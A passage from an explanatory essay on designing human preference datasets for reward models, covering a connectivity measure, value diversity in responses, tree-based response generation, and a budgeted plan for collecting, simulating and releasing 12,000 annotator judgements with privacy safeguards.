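The infimum corresponds to the two functions that are hardest to distinguish using the training pairs, relative to how much they differ on the test pairs. Adding a constant to either function for each prompt does not change the measure, because the formula contains only differences within prompts. A dataset therefore does not score worse for having separate prompts, provided that the model's features link them.

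For a single prompt with a fixed list of *m* responses and no features, the measure reduces to the Laplacian. Pukdee and colleagues use a slightly different denominator in this case, the variance of $f-g$ across the responses. Let $h = f-g$, with an average of zero, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between responses *i* and *j*. Then the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(h_i-h_j)^2}{\frac1m\sum_i h_i^2} = m\,\frac{h^{\top}Lh}{h^{\top}h}$$

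where *L* is the Laplacian with weights $w_{ij}$. Its minimum is *m* times the algebraic connectivity. For six responses, that gives 2.4 if annotators compare all pairs equally often, 1.2 for a star, 1.0 for a ring and 0 for two separate triangles.

For a linear reward model, connectivity depends on the combination of features whose differences are smallest in the training pairs relative to the test pairs. Suppose length and formality vary independently. If differences in length are as large in the training pairs as in the test pairs, but differences in formality are only a tenth as large, the squared ratios are 1 and 0.01, so the connectivity is 0.01. Learning the weight on formality would take about 100 times as many judgements as it would with pairs like the test pairs. If the responses in each training pair never differed in formality, the connectivity would be zero.

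Giving the model more features or a more flexible form can only lower the measure, because it adds functions that might differ on the test pairs. If a simple linear model scores poorly, any richer model that includes it will therefore score no better.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound, inversely proportional to the connectivity, on the average squared error in score differences. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual error may be much smaller. In their simulations with 16 items, connectivity was about 3.3 when the rejected responses were spread evenly across the whole range of quality. It fell to 0.03 when almost all of them came from the worst responses, and to 0.006 when almost all came from the best. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

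Large score differences between responses also matter, because they make a small error less likely to reverse the responses' order. When the researchers chose rejected responses to increase connectivity, accuracy improved only if the score differences were already large enough.

### The test on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then tried the measure on real data. For each of four datasets, they took 10,000 pairs and trained a linear reward model on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labeled. The margin in the table is the average size of the score differences each model learned.

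| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset of Reddit responses, had the highest connectivity and did better than the two datasets with the lowest connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback did better than SHP, which they attribute to UltraFeedback's larger margins.

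Both explanations are plausible, but four datasets are too few to test them well. Connectivity correctly predicts which dataset has higher accuracy in four of the six pairs, and margin does so in three. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, although the difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same collection, with similar prompts, response sources and differences between responses. A model trained on it could learn patterns that help on UltraFeedback but nowhere else. A fairer comparison would test each model on held-out pairs from all four datasets, preferably labeled by people, since the accuracy here measures agreement with another reward model.

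The absolute values are hard to interpret too. By the general definition, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's was only 0.0009 on its own test set. Random differences between samples lower the smallest ratio when there are thousands of features, but probably not by a factor of a thousand. Comparing the four values with one another is safer than reading any of them as a fraction of an ideal.

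Other evidence fits HH-RLHF's low connectivity. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that its paired responses had much more similar text embeddings than UltraFeedback's. Pairs of similar responses provide little information about the weights. But when they trained reward models on only the less similar pairs, models with at least a billion parameters did about as well as with the same number of random pairs. Only the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, often improved. Two responses can differ a great deal overall but not in the ways that matter for the test.

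### When the responses don't differ in what matters

A dataset can pass checks based on counts and still fail to reveal an important preference. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the responses shown are secular, choices among them can't reveal this difference, no matter how many people take part.

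In their work on Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among responses written to express different values, and compared their preferences with the ordinary output of 21 language models. The models' English output leaned consistently towards secular values and self-expression, and its range covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four responses from one model included one expressing traditional values.

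The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the figure for traditional values to 60 per cent. Standard training methods also learned people's values much better from these sets than from PRISM's original responses, even though those came from 21 different models. An AI judge classified the values and was right on 80 to 91 per cent of hand-labelled examples. Errors at that rate could change the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

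An auditor can list the preferences that matter, then read a sample of pairs to see how many contain responses that differ in ways relevant to each one. If 2 per cent of 10,000 pairs differ in religious tone, only 200 give direct evidence about annotators' preferences for it.

### Responses that share an opening

How a developer generates responses can also affect how much the reward model learns from each judgement. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, propose generating the responses to each prompt as a tree. The language model writes a response, then goes back to points along it and writes different continuations. Each path from the prompt to the end of a branch is a full response, and annotators compare randomly chosen pairs of these responses. The tree describes how the responses' texts overlap, while the graph of comparisons between them may contain loops.

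Their theory resembles the calculation with resistors, because uncertainty adds up along the path between two responses. Responses are linked either directly by judgements or by similarities that a language model already recognises. Shared openings create extra similarities but make the set of responses less varied. The theory predicts that trees do better when the task is very diverse and judgements are scarce. When the links from similarity add very little uncertainty, it predicts that independent responses do better on very diverse tasks. Otherwise, it predicts that the two methods improve at the same rate.

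Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, using about 20,000 pairs per method for each. Models trained with tree-based reward models beat those trained with reward models based on independent responses in 74 per cent of contests on conversation, 63 per cent on mathematics and 58 per cent on summaries of dialogue, an average of 65 per cent. If annotators skip the shared openings, trees also reduce their average reading by 21 per cent.

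GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the final comparisons, so the gain may partly reflect how well each model learned GPT-4's preferences. The experiment would be more convincing with human judges. Trees also don't link responses to different prompts, because every branch of a tree starts from the same prompt.

### Comparing across prompts

The most direct way to join two islands is to show an annotator two prompts, each with a response, and ask which response served its user better. Joining 10,000 prompts this way, without relying on features, would take at least 9,999 judgements. These judgements are also harder to make than ordinary comparisons. Someone who prefers a correct diagnosis to a good poem may be judging the importance of the request instead of the quality of the response.

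*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the strength of preferences on different pairs. People usually answer faster when they have a strong preference, so the method sorts each annotator's judgements by response time and trains the reward model to give the faster judgements larger score gaps. It can also use other signs of strength, such as agreement between annotators. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

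Comparing preference strengths across prompts can show that a person's preference between two poems is stronger than their preference between two medical answers. It can't show whether the poems are better than the medical answers, because each strength is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and any constant added to both scores cancels.

Ratings can provide the missing level, since a response rated 4 out of 5 on one prompt should be better than one rated 2 on another. The data therefore determine the zero point of a reward model trained to predict ratings. Wang and colleagues trained one such model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, and it scored 93.0 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Their best model trained only on choices scored 92.7 per cent, and a model trained first on ratings and then on choices scored 93.7 per cent.

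RewardBench always compares two responses to the same prompt, so these results don't show whether scores are comparable across prompts. Ratings make scores comparable across prompts only if annotators mean the same thing by a 4 for a poem as for a medical answer. To test this, researchers could ask people to directly compare a few hundred responses to different prompts and check whether they usually prefer the higher-rated ones.

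## A worked plan for collecting 12,000 judgements

A designer starting from scratch can include the direct triangles and planned repeats that those seven datasets lack, and still spend most of the budget on new pairs. Suppose a developer wants 12,000 judgements from 300 annotators, half of them crowdworkers and half experts. Each annotator gives 40 judgements, divided as follows:

| Part | Judgements per person | Total | Distinct pairs | Purpose |
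|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs, one annotator each | 24 | 7,200 | 7,200 | Common scores and reward-model training |
| Core pairs, judged by everyone | 8 | 2,400 | 8 | Cycles, and which preferences go together |
| Repeats of four core pairs | 4 | 1,200 | None new | Lasting disagreement |
| Shared pairs, two crowdworkers and two experts each | 4 | 1,200 | 300 | Differences between the pools |

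Forty judgements per person is a normal workload. Zhang and colleagues collected a median of 67 comparisons per annotator for Community Alignment. By contrast, *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle private information, limited each of its 599 annotators to six samples. That limit brings in more people, but it is too low for each person to judge a core of eight pairs.

For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items in each of two datasets and took just under a minute per item, not counting pauses of more than 30 seconds. At that speed, 40 judgements take about 38 minutes, so an hour per person should also cover instructions and breaks. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, recruited through the website Prolific, earned $14 an hour. Zhang and colleagues' vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. With crowdworkers at $14 and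 experts at $90, the plan costs $15,600 before platform fees, or $1.30 per judgement, and the experts account for almost 90 per cent of it. Using 300 crowdworkers instead would cost $4,200, or 35 cents per judgement, which is within the 10 to 70 cents per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports for its annotation. A developer with no particular question about expertise should use only crowdworkers.

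### Building the core

The core consists of two triangles and two further pairs. The first triangle could be a long, a medium and a short answer to the same question, since people may have opposite tastes in length. In the second, each answer could be slightly less accurate but noticeably friendlier than the one before, which might produce a cycle, as Tversky's gambles did.

One of the further pairs could set a religious answer against a secular one. The other should have a clearly better answer, chosen by about nine in ten people in a pilot, because clear-cut pairs are best for comparing the pools' reliability. If the pools have the same tastes on that pair, 150 answers from each give a standard error of about 0.12 for a pool's reliability, on a scale where the average is 1.

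Every annotator repeats the same four pairs: the three that make up the second triangle and the religious–secular pair. Repeating a whole triangle lets the analyst check whether people who gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) do so again.

### Are the numbers large enough?

Each side of a triangle gets 300 first answers, more than the 67 needed to find a 60 per cent cycle or the 263 needed for a 55 per cent one. The loop sum has a standard error of about 0.2 if the three sides are independent, but the same people judged all three. The analyst can calculate an interval without assuming independence by resampling whole annotators, with all their answers.

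Individual answers give a second test. If everyone follows the cycle with 60 per cent probability on each of its three pairs, about 65 of the 300 people will follow it on all three, and about 19 will give the reverse cycle. Only about 14 of the 65 would follow the full cycle again in the repeats. If most of them did, a minority with strong cyclic preferences would explain the results better than a weak tendency in everyone.

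With 300 repeats on each of four pairs, a lasting disagreement of 0.36 has a standard error of 0.054 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.25 to 0.47. Spreading the repeats over all eight core pairs would raise the standard error to 0.076. The plan measures disagreement well on a few pairs, but it doesn't estimate the average over thousands of ordinary pairs, especially since the designer chose some core pairs because they seemed likely to divide people.

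The core also shows which preferences go together. Testing each of its eight pairs against every other pair gives 28 tests. With 300 people, the 9-point covariance in the earlier example with two types of annotator would be about six standard errors from zero. However, one or two of the 28 tests will probably look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

Each core pair can also reveal a difference between crowdworkers and experts, but only a fairly large one. A gap of about 16 percentage points would be detected four times in five.

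The 300 shared pairs give broader coverage. Each pair gets four answers, which allow two comparisons within a pool and four between pools. If the pools had opposite 2-to-1 preferences on every pair, people from different pools would disagree 11 percentage points more often than people from the same pool, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the pools had opposite preferences on only a quarter of the pairs, the gap would be about 3 points, and the analyst would probably miss it.

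### What the plan costs in breadth

The plan covers 7,508 distinct pairs, whereas using each judgement on a new pair would cover 12,000. This makes estimates of how often one model's responses beat another's modestly less precise. Under the earlier assumptions about how much prompts and annotators vary, the 95 per cent interval widens from ±0.9 to ±1.1 percentage points. The fresh and shared pairs together give about the same precision as 7,800 single judgements on separate pairs.

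A dataset of this size can be enough to train a strong reward model. Wang and colleagues used 6,766 pairs to train a reward model that ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. But each of their labels combined the judgements of several annotators, while each fresh pair in this plan has only one judgement.

A buyer who wants only pooled scores should refuse the plan if learning about disagreement would not change what they do. If they will train one model for everyone and can assign annotators to pairs at random, they should buy judgements on 12,000 fresh pairs instead. (Averaging individual people's scores requires several linked answers from each person, but 40 fresh pairs per person, recorded with an annotator ID, provide those.) If some pairs cost more to judge than others, the buyer could also use the rule in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*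 (2026), which sets each pair's probability of being labelled to minimise the average variance within a budget and makes expensive pairs less likely to be chosen. The rule needs rough estimates of the choice probabilities, so the buyer has to collect a first batch without it.

The decision also depends on why the developer is asking people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. In the first role, Coyne argues, the developer can treat disagreement as noise, which favours buying fresh pairs. If annotators are there to provide evidence of what a community prefers, or to represent it, the developer needs to know how they disagree. The developer would then also have to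 change the recruitment, because 150 crowdworkers and 150 experts would not be a representative sample.

Other aims call for different splits:

| Aim | Fresh | Core | Repeats | Shared | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General plan | 24 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7,508 |
| Pooled scores only | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Annotator types | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 5,116 |
| Cycles | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4,848 |

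A larger core of unrelated questions is more useful than triangles for finding annotator types. If there are two types, and annotators choose their type's favourite 80 per cent of the time, eight independent questions would leave about 3 per cent of people misclassified, and sixteen would leave about 0.4 per cent.

To look for cycles, the designer can randomly divide the annotators into four groups of 75 and give each group its own four triangles. Each annotator judges every side of their group's triangles twice. This covers sixteen triangles instead of two, with enough people on each to find a 60 per cent cycle.

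Estimating each person's scores requires fewer people, each giving more answers. Even if one person used all 40 judgements on six closely matched responses, the 95 per cent interval for an even match would run from 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 people giving 120 judgements each, it would run from 31 to 69 per cent, provided that people didn't just remember their earlier answers to the same pairs. Alternatively, the designer could keep 300 people, rely on known features or annotator types, and choose fresh pairs that vary in as many of those features as possible.

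### Rehearsing with a known population

Before paying anyone, the designer can run the whole study on simulated annotators. The designer first specifies a population. For example, half the people might choose the religious answer 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, while everyone follows a 60 per cent cycle in the second triangle. A program then generates 12,000 answers using the real assignment file, and the analyst runs the code intended for the real data. The code should recover a lasting disagreement of about 0.36 on the religious–secular pair and a loop sum of about 1.22. Over 200 simulated studies, about 95 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals should contain the true values. For the reward model, the analyst should compare differences in score. A small linear model is enough, and training a large one 200 times would take a lot of compute.

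Each simulated person needs to keep the same tastes across all 40 answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that track raters from item to item with ones that don't. Tracking them increased the budget needed for a significant result, and on one safety dataset the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

A rehearsal can also test how to split the judgements between new pairs and second opinions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) draws simulated studies from existing ratings, and compares rating every document once with rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulates comparisons between two AI models, and finds that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results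 than fewer responses on more items. The earlier calculation favoured new pairs over second opinions, but it was for a simple win rate, while this paper considers several measures of performance. A designer should therefore simulate the measure they plan to report.

Generating the answers with a different formula from the one used in the analysis is also worthwhile. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on choices from both a Bradley–Terry model and a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until the person decides. If the analysis recovers the known scores only when the two formulas match, the real results will depend heavily on an assumption about how people choose.

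A rehearsal would catch the mistake of randomising the layout once per pair instead of at every showing, which can make a habit of picking one side look like lasting disagreement. If the simulated people have no preferences, but half of them pick the left-hand answer 70 per cent of the time and the other half pick the right-hand answer just as often, the analysis will return about 0.16 instead of 0. This is nearly three standard errors too high, so the designer will know that something is wrong.

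A second mistake is in the statistics. A designer might reasonably move the repeats from the core to the shared pairs, to learn about ordinary prompts. But Saravanan and colleagues show that the covariance formula, applied to a sample, underestimates lasting disagreement by an average of

$$\frac{1-\mu^2}{n}$$

where $\mu$ is the true average score and *n* is the number of single answers used to estimate it. With 300 answers per core pair, the error is at most 0.003. With four answers per shared pair, it is 0.25 for an even split, so a true value of 0.36 would come back as 0.11. Averaging over 300 pairs wouldn't help, because the error goes in the same direction every time. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected formula, and comparing the two disagreement rates directly also avoids the problem.

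A simulated rehearsal can reveal only the problems the designer thinks to simulate. If real annotators remember their earlier answers and simulated ones don't, the simulation will make repeated pairs look more useful than they are. The designer can at least add some memory, a few dropouts and some careless answers to the simulation, and see how much the results change.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for human annotators. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four language models and rank them, then asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imitate each person. The imitations reproduced the average scores almost exactly. But even when shown a person's own conversations, GPT-4o picked their favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own ratings identified the model they ranked first 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also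 favoured certain screen positions much more than people did. Chatbots would therefore misrepresent the differences between people that the core is meant to measure, and nobody would know the true values needed to check the results.

### Running the study

The designer shuffles the fresh pairs and gives 24 to each annotator, then gives each shared pair to two randomly chosen people from each pool. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand implied meaning, instead had annotators specialise, with the same three people rating all 60 scenarios of a given type. That made agreement within a type easy to measure, but the researchers acknowledge that it prevented them from checking raters' consistency across types. If only experts can judge some prompts, the designer can restrict those to experts and keep the core and most of the shared pairs on subjects that both pools understand.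 Any adaptive pairing should apply only to the fresh pairs.

Each time a pair is shown, including repeats, the order of its two responses is randomised separately. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent, but the researchers could not tell whether people favoured whatever came second or whether stronger models had more often written the second response. Randomising the order this way would have distinguished the two explanations.

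Splitting the 40 judgements into two sessions of 20 allows a delay before the repeats. The first session contains the core, the shared pairs and eight fresh pairs, in random order. The second, three days later, contains the other 16 fresh pairs and the four repeats, with the earlier answers hidden. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used the same delay. People may still remember their answers, but the delay should help them forget, and the 16 fresh pairs make the repeats less noticeable.

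Some people won't come back after the first session. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations with an AI, 21 per cent of participants who passed the first attention check didn't finish. At that rate, about 380 people would have to start for 300 to finish, and the budget would have to cover the partial work of the other 80. *The AI's Poker Face* concluded that dropout was largely random because a test for differences between its four conditions gave a *p*-value of 0.064, but that is too close to the usual threshold to be much reassurance. Because the core is in the first session, the designer can compare the core answers of people who left after it with those of people who stayed. With groups of 80 and 300, the standard error of the difference on each pair would be about 6 percentage points, so the comparison would show only large differences. New recruits from the same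 pool can judge any unfinished fresh pairs.

The designer should decide in advance which annotators to exclude, using rules that don't depend on taste. Zhang and colleagues used attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and removed people who failed at least twice. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image and video generation, discarded people who picked the same side almost every time. This rule is safe when the order is randomised at every showing, because someone with no bias towards either side then has only about a 1 in 5,500 chance of picking the same side at least 32 times in 40, whatever their preferences.

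Reversing an answer is not a good reason to exclude an annotator, since the repeats are there to measure reversals. Excluding people who change their answers would make preferences look firmer than they are in the population.

### Releasing the answers without exposing the annotators

The core and the repeats would lose most of their value if the published file didn't show which answers came from the same person. But the file should never contain the recruitment platform's own IDs. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) explains that a worker's ID on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website, also identifies their account elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search for it could lead to their product reviews and from there to their name.

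*To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) replaced Prolific IDs with custom hashes, which are codes computed from the originals. An ordinary hash isn't enough, because anyone with a list of IDs could compute the same codes and match them. Random numbers are safer, but the designer has to keep a private table linking them to the platform IDs until the second session is over and the withdrawal deadline has passed. Deleting the table then protects the annotators but rules out a later follow-up. Kirk, Liu and colleagues could re-recruit people from PRISM after two years, and match their old and new answers with their consent, only because some link of this kind still existed.

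*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels usually carries little risk if the identifiers are random and the timestamps are imprecise. That is reasonable for its main case, professionals labelling medical data, but less reassuring when the labels concern religion and come with personal details. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting annotation, warns that publishing demographic information can make annotators identifiable. For example, five age bands, two genders and ten regions give 100 combinations. If each of 300 people were equally likely to fall into any combination, about 15 would be the only person in theirs. Using broader categories, or sharing demographic details only on request, would reduce the risk.

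The annotators should know before they start what the developer will publish. CEI's annotators agreed to the release of their labels but not of their written explanations. Prepared prompts also help protect privacy, because they give annotators no reason to type anything about themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) let people write their own prompts and describe their values, which produced richer data but also more text that might identify someone.

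The published file should have one row per judgement, with:

- the random annotator number, the pool and the session
- the prompt, both responses and the models that wrote them
- which response came first, and which one the annotator chose
- whether the pair was fresh, core, repeated or shared
- how long the answer took, without the date or time of day

Response times are worth keeping because methods such as Kaufmann and colleagues' use them. The developer should also publish the instructions, the pay, the code that assigned the pairs and the exclusion rules. If consent allows, the developer should keep excluded annotators' rows in the file and label them, so that others can check whether removing them changed the results.
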